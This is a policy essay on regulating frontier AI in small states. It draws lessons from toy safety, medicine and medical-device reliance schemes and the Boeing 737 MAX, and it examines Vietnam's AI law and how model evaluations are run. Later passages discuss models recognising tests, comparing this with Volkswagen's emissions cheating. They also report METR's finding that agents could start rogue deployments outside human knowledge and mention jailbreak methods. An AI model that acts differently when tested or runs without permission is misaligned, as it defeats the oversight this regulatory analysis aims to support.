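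The company then tests the train against the European toy standard. A tester pulls on each part that a child could grip, with up to 90 newtons of force, and tries to fit anything that comes off into a cylinder 31.7 millimetres wide, roughly the size of a small child's throat. If a piece fits, the train fails. The company puts the drawings, list of materials and test results in a technical file, which it must keep for ten years. It signs a declaration that the train complies and prints the CE mark on the box. If the standard did not cover some hazard, the company would need a notified body to examine a sample.

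Most shipments cross the EU border unopened, but customs officers can hold the shipment if papers are missing or the train looks dangerous. They alert the market surveillance authority, which normally has four working days to ask for a longer hold.

Months later, an inspector buys a train in a shop, and a laboratory finds that its magnets come loose. The authority asks for the technical file, orders a recall and alerts other countries. An injured child's parents can sue the maker, and they need to prove only that the train was defective and caused the injury, not that the maker was careless. They can also sue the importer, which matters when the maker is on another continent.

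Officials did almost nothing until the inspector bought the train. But the declaration still mattered, because it named a company answerable for the product and ensured that a file existed when officials needed one.

### Compulsory testing and small makers

In 2007, Mattel recalled almost a million Fisher-Price toys in the United States because of lead paint. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which requires makers to have products for children aged 12 or under tested by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) accepts. The maker or importer then issues a certificate based on the results. It must have the product retested after a material change, and usually at least once a year while production continues.

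Laboratories charge per test, regardless of how many toys are sold. The CPSC has put the cost of a test for phthalates, which are chemicals used to soften plastic, at roughly $125 to $350 per component. At the higher price, a toy with four plastic components costs $1,400 to test for phthalates alone. That adds $7 to each toy if a workshop makes 200 of them, and 1.4 cents if a factory makes 100,000.

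After craft workers and small toy companies complained, Congress gave them some relief in 2011. A business with no more than $1 million in yearly revenue from consumer products, a limit since adjusted for inflation, could register as a small-batch maker. If it made no more than 7,500 units of a product a year, it could skip the outside testing that some rules required for that product. It still had to meet every safety limit and sign a certificate. Outside tests remained mandatory for the most serious hazards, including those from lead paint, small parts and cribs.

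The CPSC later exempted some materials from testing for limits they reliably meet. Untreated wood, for example, need not be tested for certain toxic metals. Congress based its relief partly on the size of the business, but neither Congress nor the CPSC let small businesses skip the tests for the worst hazards. This is a useful precedent for AI, since a state could exempt a six-person startup from most paperwork but not from a ban on publishing models stripped of their safeguards.

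### Too few certifiers in Europe

The EU's experience with medical devices shows what can happen when a law requires outside certification before there are enough certifiers. The old rules had failed to stop the French company PIP from filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, even though a German notified body had certified its quality system. PIP knew when inspectors were coming and hid the silicone before they arrived.

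Stricter rules that took effect in May 2021 require unannounced visits and made every notified body apply for designation again. Many manufacturers needed new certificates for devices that had been on sale for years. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. A few months later, only 36 bodies held a designation under the new rules. Because certification was running late, hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found unsafe.

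In March 2023 the EU moved the main deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. Devices with old certificates could stay on sale if their makers applied for new ones in time. The extension probably prevented shortages, but it kept many devices under the rules the reform was meant to replace.

AI models would start with far fewer assessors than consumer products have, and a small country might have none. If that country's law required a certificate from a local assessor, its regulator would have to either block every model or waive the requirement in the first year. The requirement should take effect only once a specified number of assessors can accept work.

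### What turns up after sale

Testing before sale misses many dangerous products. National authorities in the EU use the Safety Gate system to warn each other about dangerous non-food products, and it carried 4,137 alerts in 2024, 15% of them for toys. This count is not a failure rate, because it rises when inspectors work harder and nobody knows how many products they didn't check. Some of the makers had also broken the rules, so better testing standards would not have stopped them.

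The Rock 'n Play Sleeper, an inclined sleeper for babies, is a more worrying case. Fisher-Price began selling it in 2009, when no mandatory US standard covered inclined sleepers. The company recalled about 4.7 million of them in 2019, after reports of more than 30 deaths. By January 2023, reported deaths had reached about 100, including at least eight after the recall. Testing the fabric for lead would not have revealed the danger.

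Those later deaths fit the CPSC's general figures on recalls, which show that recalls work well for unsold stock but badly for products already in people's homes. For recalls in fiscal years 2013 to 2016, companies corrected about 65% of the affected products overall, but only 6% of those already in consumers' hands.

### Vietnam applies the method to AI

Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, was the first comprehensive AI law to come into force in Southeast Asia, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). The law borrows many concepts from the EU AI Act, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (2026), and its core is conformity assessment of the kind used for toys and medical devices.

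In Viet Nam, whoever puts an AI system into use under its own name (the provider) classifies the system as high, medium or low risk. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before use and again after significant changes. The assessment covers risk management, data quality, technical records and human oversight, according to VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a translation from the government's news service. The provider then publishes the result on a national portal and keeps monitoring the system, according to VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026).

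High-risk systems are those on a list that the prime minister issues and can update without new legislation, according to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*. The first list took effect on 15 August 2026. The figures below come from the full text in LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

| Sector | Listed systems | Provider may assess its own system | Outside certification required |
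|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Education | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Healthcare | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Banking | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Judicial proceedings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 6 |

The six systems that need certification include one that cuts off benefits on suspicion of fraud, one that classifies people by ethnicity or religion for administrative purposes, and a robot that treats patients without a clinician confirming each adjustment. A system that clears aircraft to land without a controller's approval can be self-assessed, so the list doesn't seem to rank systems by danger. A possible explanation is that aviation has its own safety regulators, while an algorithm that stops a family's benefits may face no other outside check. The healthcare entries are harder to explain, since the one open to self-assessment also mentions fully autonomous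 surgical robots.

Many entries on Vietnam's list of high-risk AI systems apply only if no person reviews the system's output, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). If a Vietnamese bank builds a loan-approval system on a foreign frontier model, the system is on the list if it makes the final decision on loans above a threshold set by the central bank, but not if a credit officer must approve each loan independently. The bank can assess a listed system itself. This encourages human review, but an officer who must approve 300 loans a day may not really be reviewing them.

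Vietnam's AI law barely covers the frontier models that products are built on. *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, a newspaper legal advice column by Nam Dương, reproduces the rule that classification applies to AI systems, and to models only when they are components of a specific system. A startup that builds on a foreign model through an API may have to reclassify its product if its changes add risk, according to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*. A general-purpose chatbot is itself a system, but none of the 46 entries describes one, so it would seem to be medium-risk at most. Providers of medium-risk systems must notify the science ministry and tell users they are dealing with AI. None of this involves testing the model for cyberattack or biological risks.

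The prime minister could presumably add public assistants built on frontier models to the list. But the assessment would still cover only management and records unless someone wrote a test of dangerous capabilities. Officials also can't use the law's accountability duties to demand source code or model parameters.

### Foreign results and missing assessors

Vietnam already accepts test reports from recognised foreign bodies under some of its technical regulations for ordinary goods, and an annex translated by NIST (2025) lists those regulations. Product Compliance Institute's *Vietnam* (2025) also describes draft rules for recognising foreign conformity assessments, either by mutual agreement or unilaterally. A country with few laboratories has good reason to choose unilateral recognition, since it needs no laboratories of its own to offer in return.

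For AI, Vietnam's law allows certification by "registered or recognized" organisations, which could include foreign ones. The implementing decree accepts equivalent international technical documentation, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). Foreign companies therefore don't have to rewrite their documentation for Vietnam, but accepting this documentation is a much smaller step than accepting a foreign organisation's assessment.

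In May 2026, VCI Legal found it unclear which organisations had a licence to assess AI systems. Tilleke & Gibbins reported that by early June the government had not opened the portal or announced another way to file, and that guidance on assessment methods was also pending. Yet operators of existing systems were supposed to send a notice and a transition plan through the portal by the end of June.

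The list came with more time to comply. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) gives 1 September 2027 as the deadline for existing systems in healthcare, education and finance, and 1 March 2027 for those in other sectors. Systems launched within six months of 15 August also have until 1 March. The requirement to pass an assessment before use has therefore hardly been tried. Vietnam has at least limited the bottleneck seen in Europe by requiring certification for only six kinds of system.

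It imposes broader duties after launch. Providers and deployers must report urgent incidents, including loss of control, within 72 hours and other serious incidents within five working days. Officials can order a system's suspension or recall. Providers of listed systems are also liable for damage even if they followed every rule, which gives them a reason to look for dangers that the assessment leaves out.

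### How far a frontier model resembles a toy

The train's test works because two laboratories that pull on the same magnet will usually get the same answer. Methods for evaluating AI models are far less settled. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards were not ready. Some standards exist for managing AI, such as ISO/IEC 42001, but a certificate under that standard describes how a company organises its work, not what its model can do. A small state can still use the maker's declaration wherever a good public test exists, for instance by asking developers to report results on a specified simulated cyberattack. The state would have to replace the test as models become too capable for it.

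Toy makers test one train and then sell thousands like it, but the developer of a hosted model can change its weights, its safeguards or the tools it can use without changing its name. The American rule that products must be retested after a material change can apply to models too, provided that the regulator defines a material change and the developer has to announce it. Open-weight models are easier to check than toys in this respect, because anyone can compute a digital fingerprint of the downloaded file and confirm that it matches the one the tester examined. Users can still modify their copies afterwards.

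Toy regulators have learned from decades of injury reports to look for lead, loose magnets and small parts. Even so, the Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper, hurt babies in a way that the compulsory tests did not cover. A frontier model has many more uses than a baby sleeper, so its testers will miss more. Incident reporting carries over well to AI models, because each report can lead to a new test. But reports come only after an incident, which is too late if the first one is an epidemic.

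Customs officers can't inspect a hosted model at the border because it arrives over the internet, and they can't easily stop a download. A state can put the importer's duties on a local reseller, or on the ministry or bank that buys the service. Vietnam's law goes further by requiring important AI applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure if they are on a separate list. The state can in principle control them there, somewhat as it controls goods at a border, but running a closed foreign model on that infrastructure would need its developer's agreement.

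Recall works better for hosted models than for toys. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone at once, whereas toy companies struggle to get a tenth of their recalled products back from homes. Recall does not work at all for published weights. A law based on consumer-product rules could reasonably let developers launch hosted models after declaring that they comply, as long as regulators could order the service suspended. It would need to require checks on open-weight models before publication.

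Toy safety rules are written for children who chew, throw and sit on toys, not for an intelligent adult who spends weeks turning one into a weapon. The American test for child-resistant medicine packaging is a closer match for AI models, because it uses people who are trying to defeat the safeguard. Children aged about three and a half to four get five minutes with the package, then a demonstration and another five minutes, and at least 80% must fail to open it. Older adults must also be able to open it, so a maker can't pass with a package that nobody can open. Model testers can likewise check both that safeguards resist attack and that legitimate users can still use the model. They can't use the same pass mark, because a child who opens a bottle endangers one household, while a person who gets past a model's safeguards can post the method online for everyone.

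Few consumer products behave differently when they are being tested, but Volkswagen sold hundreds of thousands of diesel cars in the United States that did. Their software recognised the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering-wheel position, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the excess emissions by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

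Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised emissions tests, but a language model can learn to tell a test from ordinary use without anyone intending it. An honest developer may therefore submit accurate results that do not predict how its model will behave after release. The car industry's remedy, measuring under realistic conditions that the product can't recognise as a test, is right in principle but much harder to apply to a model that reads everything the tester gives it. A small regulator probably can't design such a test, but it can reject a laboratory's report that does not explain how the testers checked whether the model could recognise the test.

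## Relying on another country's review

A country of one million people cannot repeat the clinical trials for a new cancer drug or the test flights for a new airliner, so its regulators usually start from a larger agency's review. They spend their own time on what that agency had no reason to check, such as whether the drug stays stable in tropical heat.

The World Health Organization's guidance on good reliance practices distinguishes three ways for regulators to use each other's work. In work-sharing, two or more authorities divide a task between them. In reliance, an authority gives significant weight to another's assessment but makes its own decision and remains responsible for it. In recognition, an authority accepts another's decision, based on evidence that the other's requirements satisfy its own. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory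 Reliance Programs* (2026) builds on these definitions.

Suppose Namibia receives an application for a malaria drug. Under work-sharing, its staff might check the factory data while colleagues in Zambia check the trials. Under reliance, they would read the European regulator's report and add their own questions about Namibia. Under recognition, they would register the drug because the European regulator had. Zanzibar does this with drugs registered in Tanzania, according to *Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative*.

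The relying authority doesn't always need an agreement with the first reviewer. IMDRF advises regulators to check first whether public information is enough, since agreements take a long time to negotiate and the other authority may not be able to offer one.

### A Caribbean office with one full-time reviewer

The Caribbean Regulatory System reviews medicines for 15 member states with a combined 17 million inhabitants. It considers only products that WHO or one of nine reference regulators has already approved. During the period covered by *An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process for medicines* (Liberti, Extavour and colleagues, 2020), it had one full-time technical officer and one or two part-timers.

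The reviewer first confirms that the formula, packaging and factories match those of the approved product, then reads selected parts of the file, including data on how long the product lasts in hot, humid conditions. The office aims to finish this assessment within 90 days. If it recommends the product, each government has 60 days to accept or reject it.

The median approval time rose from 57.5 days in 2017 to 148 days in 2018. The full-time post was vacant from December 2017 until a new officer started in March. The applications also changed, from mostly products that had come through WHO's review programme in 2017 to more with approvals from reference regulators in 2018. Those regulators did not share their confidential reports, so the staff had to search their public websites. Liberti and colleagues explain that large agencies give low priority to confidentiality agreements with very small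 ones because they would gain little from them.

The evaluation, which the system's own staff helped to write, calls it effective and efficient but has no data on how many member states acted on the system's recommendations. The system has at least lasted, and by June 2025 it had recommended 353 products and shared 742 safety reports, according to The Voice's *CARPHA strengthens medicine and vaccine oversight across the Caribbean* (2025). But it needed outside money, because a $300 application fee for manufacturers would have raised only $3,300 from the 11 products approved in 2018.

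An AI office with three reviewers, though larger than this one, would be nearly as vulnerable to a resignation and just as unlikely to get confidential reports by asking for them.

### Shorter routes in Singapore and New Zealand

Singapore's Health Sciences Authority does a full review of a new medicine if no other agency has approved it. If at least one has, it does a shorter "abridged" review. It does a still shorter "verification" review if the applicant can supply full assessment reports from the agencies Singapore trusts most. The target times for the three routes have been 270, 180 and 60 working days, respectively. Medical devices also have an abridged route, which requires the applicant to show that the device's intended use is essentially the same as that of the version approved abroad. Singapore can ask for more information and makes the final decision. It has the staff for full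 reviews, so it uses reliance to save time.

New Zealand's medicines regulator, Medsafe, has long had an abbreviated route based on one foreign approval. About half of medicines go through it, and it takes half as long as a full review, according to minister David Seymour in Scoop's *Medsafe Consents Improve Year On Year, Again*. Since July 2026 companies have also had a faster route based on two approvals. Medsafe's *Verification Pathway for New Medicine Applications* (2026) lists seven recognised regulators and gives Medsafe 10 working days to check the file and another 30 to decide, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant.

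Medsafe sets strict conditions for the fast route. Provisional and emergency approvals don't count, nor do approvals that rest on another agency's review, so Singapore's abridged approvals don't qualify even though Singapore is on the list. The company must supply complete assessment reports from one regulator and reports with only limited redactions from the other. Medsafe excludes some products, including gene therapies, because local conditions could change the balance of benefit and risk. It can still refuse a medicine that has both approvals, and it will audit a sample of those it accepts.

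The New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, objected that the governing parties had promised approval within 30 days of two foreign approvals but delivered a fast track for a limited subset of medicines. That description is fair, though the route is too new to show whether the restrictions delay patients' access to medicines by much. But the restrictions do prevent several situations in which two foreign approvals would rest on a single review, or on a review of a slightly different product.

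### Joint reviews in Africa

Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia started the ZaZiBoNa scheme in 2013 to review medicines jointly, and all 16 countries of the Southern African Development Community now take part. A company sends the same file to every country where it wants to sell. Two lead assessors write a report, assessors from the active countries discuss it, and each country then makes its own decision. Namibia's regulator has only 17 staff, including eight assessors, six of whom work on joint reviews (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2022, *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative*).

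The East African figures below come from *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* (Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues, 2026), and the Zimbabwean figures come from *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions*.

| Scheme | Reviewers | Time for comparison | Time with shared or borrowed review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern African joint review | 94 assessors from nine countries | Over 650 days in some national systems (2020) | Median of 12 months to a joint recommendation |
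| East African joint review | Assessors from seven regulators | Earlier median of 553 days | Later median of 259 days |
| Zimbabwe, relying on foreign approvals | 20 assessors in the national agency | Medians of 516 to 1,673 days (2003–2015) | 133 and 159 days for two HIV products (2021–2022) |

Zimbabwe's median for new active substances had already fallen to 473 days by 2019, so reliance explains only part of its improvement. The southern African figure excludes the time each country takes after the joint recommendation. Only two of the nine active regulators thought the scheme shortened approval, and eight complained of too few staff. Five said manufacturers did not always send every country the same file. None of the companies surveyed for *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* had received a ZaZiBoNa report on time.

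In East Africa, delays also continued after the joint review. Regulators there jointly reviewed about 202 products in roughly ten years and recommended 107, according to *Evaluation of good review practices in member authorities*. In the scheme's first eight years, no more than five national regulators registered any one product. Companies sometimes decided that a market wasn't worth entering, but some also reported waiting over a year for national registration after a favourable joint review. A shared evaluation of an AI model would likewise save little time if each national regulator then started its own process with no deadline.

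### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The aviation authority in a manufacturer's home country first approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. When the manufacturer wants to sell abroad, foreign authorities can validate that certificate. Their specialists study the design and identify points where their own standards differ or the technology is new. The home authority often checks those points for them, and each foreign authority then issues its own certificate.

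Many small states accept an American or European certificate for an aircraft's design instead of doing their own technical study, and concentrate on the airlines, mechanics and individual aircraft on their own register. International rules also require a state to tell the designer's home authority when it first registers an aircraft of a given type, so that the authority can send that state safety instructions for as long as the type flies.

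The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and other authorities followed. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far each activation could move the horizontal tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

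The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. By November 2016, these employees were responsible for 79 of the 91 certification plans, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. In October 2019, a panel from the United States and nine other authorities found that the documents Boeing submitted never presented MCAS as one complete function, and that the FAA did not adequately understand it.

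Aviation regulators normally delegate some certification work to manufacturers because they could not check every part themselves and still certify aircraft. Other countries could not easily tell how little of this work the FAA had done itself. In 2018, an airline could have cited approvals of the Boeing 737 MAX from dozens of governments, but for MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, those approvals amounted to a single review, done largely by Boeing.

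After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, other countries' regulators began to use their right to disagree with the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, two days before the FAA did. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, but European regulators did their own review of the flight controls and waited until January 2021. They also let pilots silence a false stall warning that the FAA wanted left on. A state with three inspectors could not have done that review, but it could have grounded the aircraft on the first day or waited for the European decision before letting it fly again.

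### Whether the conditions hold for frontier models

Recognition is not yet possible for frontier models, because no authority issues a full public approval that another country could adopt. The EU's AI Office receives developers' reports without approving them, China's filing process mostly tests content, and the American government published no findings when it cleared GPT-5.6. A small state can still rely on individual findings, such as an institute's measurement of how well a model attacks a network. How much weight a finding deserves depends on how well it meets the conditions that medicines and aviation regulators have learned to require.

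The reviewed product has to be the same as the one on sale. According to IMDRF, Brazil's health regulator requires a device's technical specifications, intended use, manufacturer and manufacturing process to match those approved abroad. For an AI model, the list would include the exact version of the weights, the safeguards, the developer's standing instructions and the tools the model can use. Many of these can change within a week, and a developer may set different safeguards for different countries.

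A foreign evaluation can still be useful when the version tested differs from the version released. If CAISI tests a version without safeguards and finds that it cannot complete a cyberattack, the commercial version with the same weights and tools probably can't either. A finding that safeguards worked, however, applies only to the safeguards tested, and perhaps only in the languages the testers used.

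The relying office also needs access to the other country's report. Even in medicine, this often depends on the company. Under WHO's procedure for products approved by leading regulators, manufacturers decide whether confidential assessments can be shared (WHO, 2018). New Zealand requires full reports for its fast route, and a foreign regulator that doesn't want to give its report to the company can send it directly to Medsafe. For AI, Britain's AISI and the American centre publish some assessments, and the signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, have agreed to put non-sensitive findings in a shared repository.

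The 737 MAX case shows why an authority relying on another country's review should ask who did the testing as well as who signed the report. An AI evaluator may have had a week with the model, used tests the developer chose, or needed the developer's permission to publish. The authority should also avoid counting one evaluation twice. If a developer's report cites AISI's results, that report and AISI's own count as one outside evaluation. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 also counts as one. Similarly, when several regulators review a medicine together, New Zealand counts two approvals only if the company supplies two full sets of reports.

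For one country to rely on another's review, the risks have to be similar in both. A model's knowledge of virology is the same in every country, so findings about biological weapons carry over well. Hacking results carry over less well, because a hospital running old software is easier to attack than the target used in a test. Findings about safeguards may not carry over at all to a language with little training data.

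The relying office must hear about later changes. IMDRF tells regulators to decide in advance whether a product withdrawn elsewhere stays eligible. New Zealand excludes medicines that a recognised regulator has rejected on safety, quality or efficacy grounds. An AI office could require notice within two working days when a developer replaces the weights, weakens a safeguard, adds a tool that lets the model act on other systems, or withdraws the model anywhere. It shouldn't treat every withdrawal as proof of danger. The American government, for example, suspended Fable 5 without explaining its concern in detail.

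Finally, the office must be free to disagree with the foreign review. This takes a legal power to refuse and at least one person who understands the evidence well enough to use that power. A government that relies on other countries for everything may lose that person, because a skilled reviewer who only files foreign reports will look for another job. Local testing helps prevent this.

### A procedure for an office of three

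Before any application arrives, the office publishes a list of evaluators whose work it accepts and the minimum contents of a report. The report should identify the model version, describe the tests and the tools the model had, give the results, and disclose who paid and how much access the testers got. An evaluator with excellent hackers may employ no biologists, so the office can accept different evaluators for different dangers, as IMDRF suggests device regulators do for different tasks.

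A developer, a local reseller or a ministry that wants to buy a model can then apply. The file should cover cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, and include at least one evaluation of each by someone outside the developer. The timetable below assumes a hosted model and about 200 pages of documents.

| Working days | What the office does | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Checks that the file is complete and that the version on sale matches the version tested | 2 person-days |
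| 6–15 | Reads the evaluations and tests local questions | 8 person-days |
| 16–20 | Sends one round of questions, decides and publishes its reasons | 2 person-days |

The clock stops while the applicant answers. At 12 person-days per model, 30 models a year would take 360 person-days. Three people working 220 days each have 660, which leaves 300 for updates, incidents and the office's other work. Full reviews, at a month per model, would take up all of the office's time.

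To check the version of a hosted model, the office asks for a signed statement that identifies the weights, safeguards and tools. It then reruns a small sample of the published tests. Scores vary from run to run, so only a large difference is a reason to ask whether the developer has changed the model.

For the local tests, fluent speakers translate a set of dangerous requests that a foreign evaluator has already used in English, and the office compares how often the model refuses in each language. The office can also ask the regulators of hospitals, banks and power companies whether their systems resemble those attacked in the foreign tests. It should not try to repeat the biology evaluation.

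The office can accept the model, accept it only for some uses, or refuse it. It should re-examine two or three past decisions a year, as Medsafe plans to do with a sample of its own decisions, to check whether its reviewers are actually reading the reports.

#### Secret evidence

A foreign government may have tested the model and kept the results secret, as the United States does under its unpublished framework. The office can offer to read the report in confidence or accept a letter from the evaluator that states the model version, the subjects tested and the main results. If it gets neither, it should treat the evaluation as missing, even if the foreign government has announced it does not object to the release.

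#### Disagreement between evaluators

When two recognised regulators approve slightly different wording for a medicine's use, Medsafe generally adopts the more restrictive version. AI evaluators can disagree more sharply. One laboratory might report that a model completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts, while another might report that it never did.

When two laboratories report different results for a model, the office should first check whether they used the same version, tools and number of attempts. If they did, chance could still explain the difference. If the model's true success rate is 15%, a laboratory making ten independent attempts would see no successes about one time in five (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). A success is also stronger evidence than a failure, because the laboratory that saw no success may not have tried hard enough. The office should therefore plan for the more dangerous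 result unless someone shows that the test was faulty. This rule will sometimes lead the office to restrict a safe model, so the developer should be able to submit a new evaluation.

#### No outside evaluation

Many models will arrive with only the developer's own report, especially those from smaller companies. Refusing them all would favour the few developers that foreign institutes choose to test, and residents could turn to downloaded models instead. The office could permit a hosted model for six months if its developer reports no serious dangerous abilities, but bar its use in hospitals, payment systems and power companies until an outside evaluation arrives. If the developer reports a serious dangerous ability and no independent evaluator has checked the safeguards, the office should refuse permission.

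The office has fewer options once an open-weight model is public. Until someone evaluates the model, the office can keep ministries from buying products built on it and warn the people who run vulnerable systems to prepare for the most harmful capabilities the model might have.

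## What a technical review of a frontier model involves

An office that relies on other people's evaluations needs to know how testers produce them so that it can tell good ones from bad ones. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 is a convenient example because it covered a single danger and took little time. The testers published their findings on the model's hacking ability in July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI launched the model as a hosted service and before the weights came out.

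### Defining the threat and choosing the tests

Testers start from a threat model, an account of who might do harm, to whom, and which steps the AI would help with, because "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test. For Kimi K3, the main threat was an attacker who already has a foothold in a company's network and tells the model to carry out the rest of the attack. The result therefore can't be used to judge whether the model could trick an employee into revealing a password. Readers often have to work out such limits for themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which surveys outside assessments of AI companies and proposes stronger ones, found that neither companies nor evaluators typically publish substantive threat models.

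The testers chose two tests to fit the threat. One was AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The other was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 known flaws in Chrome's code. Models earn credit for reaching milestones on the way to a working attack, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 never reached the last milestone and would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test, but it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, according to NIST.

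### What each level of access allows

The testers used Kimi K3 as a hosted service, and its setup limited them to a selection of their usual tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had more access when it reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards). It also shared the model's raw chain of thought, which is the working a model writes out before responding, and answered a questionnaire about risk.

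| Access | What a reviewer can do | What the reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests like any customer | What ordinary users can get, though refusals may hide an ability |
| Version without safeguards | Test without filters or refusals | The least that the model is capable of |
| Visible reasoning | Read the chain of thought | Whether a failure was a refusal or a real limit |
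| Word probabilities | See how likely each possible next word was | More precise results from fewer runs |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | Whether a little training removes safeguards or brings out hidden abilities |
| Weights | Examine the calculations inside the model | Weaknesses that its answers alone do not reveal |
| Internal documents | Compare the developer's claims with its records | Whether the developer's tests and precautions support its conclusions |

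*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access into three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only query the model and receive little information about it, which may be enough for a minor update. The middle level adds a partial view of the model's internals and suits a significant jump in ability. The highest includes fine-tuning and comprehensive documentation, for cases where the release decision depends on the result. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice, and these levels are an attempt to define it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most evaluators still had only the same access as ordinary users at the end of 2025.

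Developers have some reason to limit testers' access. A tester with deep access could leak trade secrets or learn how to defeat the safeguards, and supervising testers takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts can address most of these concerns.

Regulators don't need the developer's permission to examine a model once its weights are public. Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports, and UK AISI had planned to run its fuller set of tests at that point. Any regulator with the hardware can now fine-tune the model or examine its internals, but regulators get this access only after the model can no longer be withdrawn.

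Internal documents let reviewers reach conclusions that they could not reach by querying a model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they use and monitor AI agents. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down. METR says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that the depth of access let it state this limit without the caveats that earlier projects needed.

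### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model's failure at a task means little unless the testers tried hard to make it succeed. Testers adjust the instructions, give the model tools, such as the ability to run commands, and let it work for a long time. They measure the length of an attempt in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Kimi K3 could use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt on the simulated network.

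A model may fail a test because its token budget was too small. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model was still improving at 100 million tokens and expected further gains from a larger budget. Related work by UK AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Suppose each doubling adds five percentage points. Going from 10 million to 80 million tokens then adds 15 points, and adding another 15 takes 640 million tokens. If the price rises in proportion, each of these eightfold increases would turn an $85 run into a $680 one. A report that says a model "could not" complete an attack should therefore state the token budget, and readers should assume that a criminal might spend more.

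Testers also need enough expertise to see why a model failed. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers that come before the industrial part, so AISI warned that the result did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

### Testing the safeguards

To compare abilities, the Kimi K3 assessment tested the leading American models with their safeguards switched off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The results therefore rank the models by ability, and the order might be different if they were ranked by how easily a criminal could use them.

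Counting refusals is the simplest way to test safeguards, but it mainly measures protection against casual misuse. A determined attacker will rephrase, split a task into innocent-looking parts or use software to search for weaknesses. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. A useful report on safeguards has to include who attacked them, for how long and with what tools. Testers should assess an open-weight model as if it had no safeguards, since users can remove them.

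### Comparing the model with people and older tools

A model adds little danger if an attacker could do the same thing as easily without it. AISI estimates that the simulated network attack would take a human expert 20 hours, so a model that completes it replaces two or three days of skilled work.

For biology, a controlled trial gives better evidence. Researchers randomly divide novices into two groups, let one use the model and give the other only ordinary internet access, then compare how far each gets. This takes laboratory space, volunteers and weeks of supervision.

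Comparing a new model with older ones takes less work. An attacker could already download GLM-5.2 when Kimi K3 appeared, so the extra danger from publishing Kimi K3's weights was roughly how much more dangerous it was than GLM-5.2. But small increases can add up to a large one over many releases, and an office that compares each model only with the one before it may never find a release alarming.

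### Judging uncertainty and writing the finding

NIST also placed Kimi K3 on a general scale of hacking ability, where 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A model that solves half the tasks at a given difficulty would solve about 91% of them if it scored 400 points higher. Kimi K3's score is less certain than the other models' scores because it is based only on ExploitBench.

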